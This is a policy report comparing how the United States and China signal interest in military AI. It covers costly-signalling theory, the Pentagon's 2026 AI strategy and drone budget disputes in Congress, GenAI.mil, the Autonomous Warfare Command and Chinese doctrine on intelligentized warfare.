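# Military and security AI in the United States, China, Russia, France and India: what governments have signalled, why they want it, and whether competition speeds up AI

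## What is military AI, and how can a government's interest in it be read?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any task, from filling in travel forms to guiding weapons. Since 2017 the governments of the United States, China, Russia, France and India have all publicly said they want it. They have also published strategies, opened offices and asked for money, and some have used AI in war. These kinds of evidence often conflict, since a government may talk a great deal about AI but spend little on it, or buy it without saying so.

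Definitions of AI vary, but *The Very Long Game*, a comparison of 25 countries, found that most armed forces use something close to the US Department of Defense's 2018 wording: "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". (The administration has called the department the Department of War since 2025.) Most current systems rely on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. What counts as "military" also varies. In some countries, soldiers also police borders and fight organised crime, as Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2025). A face-recognition system for border guards may therefore count as military AI in one country and as police equipment in another.

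### What armed forces use it for

Weapons are only one part of military AI, though public debate often centres on "killer robots". The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) listed 18 military tasks that come before anyone selects or attacks a target, and reviewed what AI could do for each. They cover command, information management, logistics and training. Five groups of uses are enough for reading governments' intentions.

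Among military uses of AI, office work and logistics probably involve the most people. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Staff can now use ChatGPT for chores such as travel forms. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the platform had more than two million users in a single week.

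Intelligence analysis involves sorting through data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted messages, which produce far more than human analysts can look at. Palantir, an American data company, sells a platform called MetaConstellation for this work. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe how it combines these feeds with ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models then pick out vehicles and buildings, other software searches text for clues about who is where, and analysts can ask the system questions in plain English.

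Decision-support software goes further and proposes options, such as targets, to a human commander. Armed forces have had such programs since the 1970s, when specialists wrote the decision trees by hand. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of analysts asking a system to find and rank the targets in an area, which AI agents do by combining intelligence. A human still authorises the strike, but the software has already influenced that decision. Armed forces want these tools because they shorten the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

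The fourth group is weapons guidance and autonomy. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Much of the AI in weapons does less than that. For example, it may only steer a drone over the last stretch after the radio link to its operator has failed. Wood and colleagues distinguish this from weapons that act alone throughout an engagement and from swarms that act together. Merops, an AI-powered system for shooting down drones, appeared at a NATO live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025. Greater autonomy is attractive mainly because of the number of drones involved. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) expects drone swarms too large for human defenders to keep up with.

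Cyber operations, the attack and defence of computer networks, have the least public documentation. AI can monitor a network for signs of a break-in or search an opponent's software for flaws. One public example is a €50 million French contract with Airbus to put AI into the armed forces' weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems. Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues describe it in *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a student research project at the University of Pennsylvania for UNIDIR.

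Interest in one of these groups is poor evidence of interest in another. Knowing that two million people use a chatbot tells us almost nothing about whether their government wants autonomous weapons. Even when a government clearly wants a technology, its armed forces may be slow to adopt it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to trace eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon's call for rapid change and actual adoption. Most of the armed forces covered in *The Very Long Game* wanted AI to improve what they already do, and few were looking for new ways to fight.

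### Companies build it, and civilians use the same models

Many of the twentieth century's famous technologies were developed for the military before civilians used them. British researchers invented radar in 1935, and in the 1960s and 1970s the United States developed the internet, computer chips and satellite positioning for military purposes, as Clapp recounts in *Defence and artificial intelligence* (2025), a briefing for the European Parliament. AI mostly moves in the other direction, from civilian to military use. Private companies usually develop the frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Training and running these models takes a lot of compute (the chips and data centres behind AI), and commercial demand, starting with computer games, made the most advanced chips affordable to develop.

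This makes language models a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military applications. They need much less alteration for military use than lorries, which factories have to build differently for the army. The Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok models on GenAI.mil are approved versions of products that the public uses. In early 2025 the Chinese state arms maker Norinco showed a combat vehicle that ran on DeepSeek, a model from a civilian start-up.

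This gives AI companies leverage that makers of artillery shells never had. The American company Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and when talks failed, it declared the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent reports that in August 2026 a federal judge found that designation illegal.

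It also makes defence budgets a worse guide than they used to be. A state can gain military capacity from civilian data centres that appear nowhere in its defence accounts, while a large defence purchase of AI may be little more than new office software. But civilian strength in AI carries over to military use only up to a point. Consumer companies get abundant data from their customers, but *The Very Long Game* stresses that armed forces are short of data, and an enemy will jam or deceive the sensors that supply it.

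### A ladder of signals

A public signal is anything a government does openly that lets outsiders judge what it wants. The signals below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Signal | What it costs the government | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Almost nothing, beyond embarrassment if nothing follows | Leaders boast, or talk up a rival to win support at home |
| Strategy | Staff time, and published goals that critics can check later | The goals may be vague, and the real plan may be secret |
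| New office | Salaries, and a quarrel over who is in charge | Old work may continue under a new name, while rivals see a new capability |
| Budget request | Little, until the legislature agrees | Officials may ask for more than they expect to get, and cite a rival's supposed lead as the reason |
| Money voted | Funds that other programmes could have had | Secret budget lines hide some AI; a fashionable label inflates the rest |
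| Contract | A legal obligation to a named supplier | The headline figure may be a ceiling, sellers advertise, and outsiders may take one project for a national effort |
| Use in war | Lives at risk, and methods the enemy can study | Each side claims success, few outsiders can check, and the losing side may overrate the enemy's machines |

The idea of ranking them by cost comes from the study of international crises. A government that would not fight has reason to claim that it would, so its rivals discount the claim and watch for steps that a bluffing government would be unwilling to take. Scholars call these steps costly signals. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders can tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which costs money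 whatever happens next.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that this distinction combines two questions: whether the cost falls now or later, and whether it depends on the government keeping its word. The answers give four combinations, and Quek named the two that were missing. Installment costs fall due later whether or not the government keeps its word, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs fall immediately, but a government can recover them by doing what it promised. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four mechanisms to AI. For example, a public pledge to test models ties hands, and building the test facilities sinks costs. Many of CSET's examples concern promises of restraint, but the same reasoning applies to ambition, since a government that only wants to look modern will make speeches about military AI but be reluctant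 to pay for it.

Quek also ran experiments on how believable each kind of signal is. For three of the four, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. The exception was reducible costs, which made a signal more credible even when they were small. If governments judge one another in the same way, which such experiments cannot settle, a small AI office or a modest pilot project should do little to persuade rivals.

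Quek notes in a footnote that when the United States announces a base abroad, it sinks no cost until construction starts. A budget request is like that announcement. It shows what the executive would like, but the executive gives up almost nothing by asking. A vote to approve the money shows that other politicians, who have other uses for it, have agreed to give it up.

The American budget for 2027 shows how wide the gap between a request and its funding can be. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, including more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Of the total, $350 billion was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass both chambers by simple majority. That part included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for autonomous systems. By August three of the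 four committees that handle the defence budget had published their bills, and none had included the reconciliation money, as McDougal explains in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee offered the group $1 billion. The fourth bill, from the Senate Appropriations Committee, has an additional $3 billion for the group, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*.

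Those sums were only proposals. Congress normally authorises defence programmes and appropriates the money for them in separate steps, and the amounts can differ. For selected weapons, the House proposed to authorise $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon had requested, while House appropriators proposed $3.2 billion less (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026) that in late November the ordinary 2027 appropriations were still unsettled and Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation.

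On the committees' figures, citing the $54.6 billion request as American spending on autonomous warfare would overstate it by a factor of eighteen or more. The Pentagon may sincerely want all of the money, but it placed the item in the part of the budget least certain to pass, and Congress had not agreed to it. Whether funding is one-off or yearly also matters. The Senate Appropriations Committee moved some of the one-off requests into the regular yearly budget, and argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that real progress depends on steady increases: "None will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone." In Quek's terms, a place in the yearly budget comes close to an installment cost, though a later Congress can still end the funding.

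The test works less well where parliament is weak. China's legislature does not turn down the government's budget, so its vote adds hardly any information beyond the request itself, and readers have to rely more on contracts and equipment in service.

### Secrecy, boasting and inflated rivals

Secrecy hides evidence at every level. A government may spend heavily on a hidden programme without signalling anything, so silence doesn't prove indifference. People most often complain about Chinese and Russian defence accounts, with good reason. Clapp cites estimates that China's real military spending is 40 to 90 per cent above the published figure, or about $330 billion to $450 billion for 2024. There is no reliable way to find the share spent on AI. Secrecy is also a problem in democracies. The Brennan Center, an American legal research institute, writes that even Congress often cannot learn which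 kinds of AI the Pentagon is adopting or how well they work. Companies own many of the systems, and the center doubts that the Pentagon itself has the data it would need to monitor them. Wood and colleagues concede that describing some military systems takes educated guesswork.

Boasting can have the opposite effect, making military AI look more capable than it is. Suppliers want sales, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Armed forces boast too. A research team with Chinese military funding announced that its AI for designing warships' electrical systems was 100 per cent accurate. In discussing such announcements, Grantland and colleagues cite a Brookings Institution assessment that outsiders cannot judge the maturity of China's military AI with high confidence. They also point out that China's newer systems have never been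 used in combat.

The third distortion comes from observers. *The Very Long Game* warns that its summary sometimes treats a single project as a national priority, which can make the project look more important than it is. Officials who want money or freedom from restrictions have a motive to overstate a rival's projects in the same way. When the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", which presupposes that a rival will not slow down. That belief may be correct, but it can also feed a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety alarm others into responding, and this can lead to an arms race. Clapp's briefing describes a global AI arms race as already under way, but it describes Chinese spending only as "potentially matching or even exceeding" the American level.

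The five governments are useful to compare because they have nuclear weapons and early statements about AI in common, but differ widely in spending and circumstances. Each has to consider how AI might affect its nuclear arsenal. All made high-level statements about AI between 2017 and 2019, including President Vladimir Putin's remark about ruling the world, China's national AI plan, the US defence strategy of 2018 and a French military AI strategy in 2019, so there are seven years or more of actions to compare with those statements. The Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI was about $1.8 billion in 2024 alone, while France plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. This report leaves out Britain, which also has nuclear weapons and which Grantland and colleagues include, because the five already cover the two largest AI powers, a state at war, a mid-sized European power that wants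 to be self-reliant, and a developing country that borders two nuclear-armed rivals.

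## What has the United States said and done?

American planning for military AI goes back to the Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched in November 2014. An offset is a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's larger numbers. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and on guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia were catching up in guided weapons. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, looked for a third advantage in autonomous machines and in soldiers working alongside them.

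In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video and grew into a system that American forces have used in combat. The Pentagon's first AI strategy, in 2018, cited Chinese and Russian investment as a reason to hurry and made a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a larger Chief Digital and AI Office. A second strategy, in November 2023, gave priority to data, on the grounds that AI would be no better than the data it learned from.

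The Replicator programme tested whether the Pentagon could buy autonomous systems quickly. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised to field "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months, to counter China's advantage in numbers. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Announcing a target with a deadline tied the government's hands in Fearon's sense, because it exposed the government to criticism if it fell short. According to press reports, hundreds had been delivered by August 2025.

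In 2025, under the Trump administration, the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which "essentially absorbed" Replicator, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The group's huge budget request for 2027 therefore partly continued an effort that had already missed one target.

### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum ordering the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. He wrote that staff should ask how they would have designed a procedure, a tactic or a whole way of fighting if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it accordingly, rather than just add AI to existing work.

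Hegseth presented the effort as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, though Hegseth did not define the word. The Pentagon released the memo and two others the following Monday. In a speech that day at a SpaceX factory in Texas, Hegseth said the Pentagon had been running a "peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran an arms race. The three memos also placed the Pentagon's technology offices under its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and broke up a sprawling internal database called Advana, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*.

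The core of the strategy is a list of seven "Pace-Setting Projects".

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Fighting | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it, and expand those that work |
| Agent Network | Fighting | AI agents help commanders to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain |
| Ender's Foundry | Fighting | Faster and better simulations, with results that feed into the design of systems and into operations |
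| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence, such as findings about an enemy's equipment, leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | "Dynamic pressure" on opponents, with effects that analysts can interpret, replaces fixed postures as a means of deterrence |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | All three million staff get commercial AI models, at every level of secrecy |
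| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Staff get a standard method for building AI agents that handle office procedures |

Swarm Forge and Agent Network bear most directly on the use of force. The Pentagon's summary, *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, describes this part of the plan as "AI-powered swarms and battle management agents". Project Grant is the hardest to interpret, because the memo describes it in one sentence and does not define "dynamic pressure". Other initiatives are in classified annexes, so the seven projects are only the public part of the plan.

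Hegseth set deadlines for most of his orders. Each project has one named leader, who reports progress to the deputy secretary every month and had six months to give the project's future users a first demonstration. Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks all of these by speed and impact.

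The orders on data address the shortage described in section 1. Military records are spread over thousands of systems whose owners often have little reason to share them. Hegseth gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data and how to access it. The Pentagon had first ordered such catalogues in May 2021, so the new deadline suggests he was not satisfied with the response. He also authorised the Chief Digital and AI Office to release any of the department's data to users with a security clearance and a valid purpose. Offices that refuse its requests must justify each refusal to Michael within seven days, and he can take the matter to the deputy secretary.

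A similar approach applies to internal rules. Michael was to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The "blockers" Hegseth wanted to eliminate included obstacles in data sharing, security approval of software, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. Some of these cause needless delay, but testing and certification also catch faults before a system reaches soldiers. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is also an internal rule, though the memo does not mention it.

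Hegseth also tied projects' continued funding largely to measures of how much people use an AI system and how much it affects their mission. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment will review the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. These rules give units a reason to use AI whether or not it helps, since usage is much easier to count than effect on a mission. Hegseth also ordered that new models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release and that AI contracts must permit "any lawful use".

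Hegseth set deadlines that outsiders can check but committed little money. He promised "substantial resources" for compute without giving a figure. He also pointed to one-time funds Congress had approved in 2025 and to the hundreds of billions of dollars private companies were investing in AI.

### GenAI.mil and the intelligence agencies

Of the seven projects, GenAI.mil has the clearest public record of use, partly because it was already running when Hegseth made it a Pace-Setting Project. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supply its models, but Anthropic does not, after the dispute over contract terms. The Chief Digital and AI Office had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with all four developers in mid-2025.

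The two million weekly users show that staff have adopted GenAI.mil quickly, and make it look like a success by the memo's standard, which rewards usage. But using a chatbot to write travel forms is a much smaller change than redesigning the work around AI. Providing access "at all classification levels", as the memo promises, is also harder than providing it on ordinary office computers, because secret networks are cut off from the public internet and suppliers have to install and update their models there separately.

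The intelligence agencies took up AI early, but much less is public about them. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, took over the image-recognition part of Maven. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises public material and answers questions about it. Several of these agencies belong to the Pentagon, and Hegseth's memo requires them to open up their data on the same timetable as the armed forces, but the CIA is outside his authority. The government publishes a yearly total for national intelligence spending but no figure for the AI within it. The Pentagon has published how much money it wants for autonomous weapons, but has said little about what it has achieved with them.

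### How much of the money is for drones, and how much for AI?

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended on 30 September. The request for fiscal 2027 was $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of that was in the ordinary budget, and the other $53.6 billion was in the reconciliation request.

DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) noted that officials had been "tight-lipped" about the group's work since 2025. When they presented the budget in April, the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, called the group a "pathfinder". He said it was testing companies' systems, along with software for coordinating autonomous machines, and that the armed services would run many of the resulting programmes. The request was for research and development money. Lieutenant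 General Steven Whitney told reporters that such money can buy equipment, but typically not a large quantity of any one item. He argued that this suits drones, which now change within weeks.

As far as outsiders can tell, most of the money was for drones and related equipment. The Pentagon's total of more than $70 billion consisted of $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (supplying troops under attack) and $21 billion for munitions, defences against drones, and advanced systems such as uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters. A year earlier, the Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. None of these figures separates spending on aircraft from spending on the AI that may guide them, and human pilots still fly many military drones by radio link.

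According to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, about $103 billion of the reconciliation money was for next-generation technology and autonomy, a category that includes cheap autonomous systems, AI and counter-drone systems. If the group's $53.6 billion belongs to this category, as the description suggests, about $49 billion remains for everything else in it. AI could account for anything from a small part to most of that $49 billion. The whole category is in accounts that Hegseth's office manages, and the public budget documents give limited information about what such accounts would pay for. CSIS points out that this gives his office flexibility and makes it harder for Congress to check the spending.

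The agreements with the four AI developers are worth at most $800 million in total, about 1.5 per cent of the $54.6 billion requested for the autonomous warfare group. They leave out much of military AI, including computing, data work and the software inside weapons. Still, the $54.6 billion request is mostly for developing and buying drones, so it is a poor measure of planned American spending on military AI.

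### Why reconciliation stalled

Defence money normally comes from yearly appropriations bills. In the Senate these usually need 60 of 100 votes to move forward, so the Republican majority needs some Democratic votes, and Democrats can ask for more civilian spending in return. A procedure called reconciliation avoids the 60-vote requirement, but both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution that limits how much the reconciliation bill may spend. Republicans used this procedure in 2025 to give defence about $157 billion, which the Pentagon can commit to contracts until 2029.

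The administration wanted to use the procedure again for 2027. The White House budget office openly gave a political reason, saying it hoped to pay for Republican priorities without matching increases for civilian programmes. Hurst's reasons were more practical. He said the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit the money, and that the procedure suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology such as the group's drones.

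The plan stalled at the budget resolution. Republicans passed one in April 2026 but used it for a law that gave $70 billion to immigration and border enforcement and nothing to defence, so they needed another. The House passed its version in July with $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of the $350 billion request. The Senate's version had the same amount, and senators postponed the vote until after their August break. According to CSIS, some feared that the bill would hurt Republicans in the November elections, and others objected to its voter-identification measures. Supporters of higher defence spending thought $60 billion was too little, but a larger sum would have upset Republicans who wanted spending cuts to pay for it.

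Narrower Republican majorities made this worse. The 2025 bill had taken months to negotiate even before the party's majorities in both chambers shrank, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns* reported. In July, the White House (2026) "strongly" urged Congress to adopt the extra funding, without success.

Some of the resistance came from Republicans who supported the programmes. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee that writes the defence spending bill, said he believed the programmes were critical and therefore belonged in the ordinary budget, with its usual scrutiny. Breaking Defense's *Here’s what’s at risk if the Pentagon’s $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026) quotes another lawmaker who warned that shutting out Democrats creates a long-term problem, because a programme supported by only one party is vulnerable when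 the other party takes power.

The Senate Appropriations Committee also objected that the Pentagon had been slow to use the money it already had. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence funds. The committee argued that companies invest in research and factories when they can expect steady orders, which one-time money does not promise. That argument weakens Hurst's case for flexibility, at least for weapons that need new production lines. It applies less to software and small drones, where a large fixed order could leave the Pentagon with thousands of outdated machines.

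In September Hurst told reporters that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would ask Congress to move its priorities into the ordinary budget and to cut or delay other programmes to make room. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who works on the Pentagon's drone task force, worried that the group's momentum would fade if it did not get "something", according to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026). On 19 November Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". He thought any smaller bill would first have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

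### What the Senate's November bill offers instead

In November, Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their ordinary defence bill. Their choices show which of the administration's priorities they were willing to fund every year. The table compares three large items.

| Item | Requested through reconciliation | In the Senate bill's ordinary budget |
|---|---|---|
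| Multi-year contracts for munitions | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Golden Dome, a national missile defence shield | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | $3 billion |

The senators kept about 93 per cent of the money for munitions and just over half of that for Golden Dome, but less than 6 per cent of that for autonomous warfare. One likely reason is that the munitions request covered named missiles already in production, while the Pentagon had described its drone plans only in broad terms. American munitions stocks were also low after the year's military operations, a problem the committee stressed in its explanation of the bill.

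The $3 billion is part of a $6.2 billion total for drones and defences against them. Another $2 billion of that total supports Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, for which the House Appropriations Committee had proposed $1.4 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee says it spread these funds across the armed services so that all of them treat drones as a priority. Hegseth, by contrast, has been moving towards a single organisation for autonomous weapons.

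Even so, Congress has not rejected the technology. The House and Senate proposals are both far below the request but well above the group's 2026 budget. The House's $1 billion would be more than four times that budget, and the Senate's "additional" $3 billion would be about 13 times. It is unclear from the committee's summary whether the Senate money would come on top of the $1 billion in the original request. If it does, the total would be nearly 18 times the 2026 budget.

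A stopgap measure funds the government until 11 December while Congress decides. Such measures usually continue the previous year's ordinary spending and do not let the Pentagon start new programmes or speed up production unless Congress makes an exception. Programmes paid for through reconciliation get nothing from them. Hurst said in September that he expected the final decisions in the new year. If Whitney is right that drones change within weeks, a delay of a few months matters more for them than for most weapons.

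### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new military headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026 in a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia. Its job is to bring the forces' scattered drone efforts together under a commander of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. He said it would have "service-like authorities". The American armed services recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands take those forces into action, so a command with some powers of a service could do both. The closest precedent is Special Operations Command, which has its own budget and buys some of its own equipment.

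The case for combining these powers comes from Ukraine, where soldiers report a drone's faults to its makers and get an improved version soon afterwards. Hegseth concludes from that war that the military needs a system built to adapt, whatever type of drone it uses. He wants people at the front to have more say over what the military buys, and to work directly with engineers and entrepreneurs. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth put a temporary team, Project Agincourt, in charge of preparing the command over the following year. Owen West and Max Strasiser lead the team. West took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies. Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, had led the development of uncrewed systems.

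In the same speech Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will study the future of warfare and the technologies it will require. Its directors include Musk and Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Both men's companies sell to the Pentagon, so they will be advising on needs their own products might meet.

Such a command already had some support in Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a yearly defence policy bill that would permit, but not require, the Pentagon to create a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command". The command would have special powers to test equipment and limited powers to buy it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). In July Democrats blocked the bill from reaching the Senate floor because they opposed the war with Iran and thought the defence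 budget too large.

Money is a second obstacle. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the command's start-up funds were to come from the stalled reconciliation bill. The command also needs people. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service is to set up its own component of the command, and that the services are creating new career paths for specialists in autonomous systems. These steps, announced in a speech, may last because careers and units are harder to undo than a temporary project team.

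In a one-page memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser planned to send the services instructions on robotics careers by 4 December, discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of the month, and submit a nominee for commander to President Trump by 7 January 2027. The command should have its first working capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the two men wrote that if no law came, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). He could then open some form of the headquarters on time using his existing powers, though Congress would still have to provide any new money.

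## What has China said and done?

The Chinese government made AI a national priority in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The State Council expected AI to transform defence as well as science and the economy, and described it as a focus of competition between great powers. According to *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), the plan stresses military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian companies and universities serve military needs, but does not detail any military applications. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) quotes a slightly more specific government statement, which lists command and decision-making, "military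 deduction" (roughly, war-gaming) and defence equipment.

China's 2019 defence white paper also mentions AI only briefly. In it, the government wrote that war was changing from an "informatised" form, built on information networks, towards an "intelligentised" one, in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. The government thought this change was at an early stage and did not say when it would be complete.

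China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has published no AI strategy, while the Pentagon has published three since 2018. Outsiders have to infer the PLA's intentions from speeches, military journals and procurement notices.

### From networked to intelligentized warfare

Chinese military theorists divide the history of war into stages dominated by blades, firearms, machines and now information networks, and they expect AI to dominate the next. This scheme has practical consequences because the PLA bases its strategic guidelines on its official definition of the current form of war. Puranen and Kukkola studied Chinese books, journals and newspaper articles from 2014 to 2024 to find out what the theorists think AI will change.

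They start from networked warfare, in which sensors, communications and guided weapons form a single "operation system". An army fighting this way can paralyse the enemy's forces without destroying them all, by hitting command posts and radars or by disrupting the flow of information. People are the weak point in the system, because a modern network collects far more data than they can process.

AI is supposed to remove this bottleneck. Machine-learning programs would sort the data as it arrives from satellites, drones and public sources, and give commanders a current picture of the battle. A commander would set a broad objective, and other algorithms would use that picture to suggest several plans for reaching it. Some Chinese authors call this partnership "hybrid intelligence" and see it as much closer than an officer's relationship with an ordinary computer.

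Unmanned systems would then do more of the fighting. They need no cockpit or life support, and an army can copy software into a new drone instead of training another pilot. Theorists expect drones to work alongside people at first, for example by accompanying piloted fighters, and later to operate in autonomous swarms. Changing groups of smaller machines would gradually replace large ships and aircraft, and people would command from the rear.

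The theory also covers the "cognitive domain", meaning what people perceive, believe and decide. If both sides have good information, the side that acts on it faster has the advantage, so the PLA would try to speed up its own decisions while confusing the enemy's leaders. Theorists call the resulting advantage "supremacy of intelligence", and think it depends on better algorithms and data as well as psychological attack. Cognitive operations can also target a whole population through propaganda, and can begin before fighting starts.

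The theorists Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng forecast three phases of military AI. In the current phase, which they expect to peak by 2030, AI takes over routine tasks such as intelligence analysis. In the second, around 2050, drones and small swarms fight with less and less human supervision. In the third, which they do not date, AI commands entire formations. Their forecast is not a PLA programme, but it suggests that even enthusiasts think fully automated war is a long way off.

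Many Chinese authors argue that if China adopted AI first, it could challenge American dominance even if only a small share of its forces used the technology. Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University also warned in 2018 that autonomous weapons reduce the casualties and political damage of going to war, and could therefore make governments readier to use force.

### Xi's call for an "intelligent military system"

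On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to expand the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies". These technologies and a better information network were to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). Xi also told the PLA to meet its modernisation goals for 2027, its centenary, and to test its capabilities rigorously under combat conditions.

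Xi announced no money or programme, but his instruction counts for more than a speech by a politician who doesn't control the budget. Officers and officials now have a reason to show progress on AI, much as Hegseth's memo gave American units a reason to use it. Xinhua's report includes the word "gradually" and has none of the 30-day deadlines that fill the American strategy.

By late August, two articles on the same theme had appeared in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal. Sizov (2026) describes them in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, urged the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to find the best plans and let AI automate decisions in real time. He expected cognitive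 warfare to be the core of advanced combat power. In the other, scholars from two military universities gave AI a more modest role, helping commanders process information and draw up plans. Journal articles take time to write, so these may not have been responses to Xi's speech.

*PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, returned to the subject on 12 November with China Military Online's *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (roughly, "Understanding how combat systems become intelligent"). The article predicts that the change will come in stages. The PLA would first add AI to existing forces to make them more efficient. Once AI was widely used, the old structure would get in the way, and the PLA would have to reorganise its units and chains of command. In the last stage, the whole system would learn and adapt during a war.

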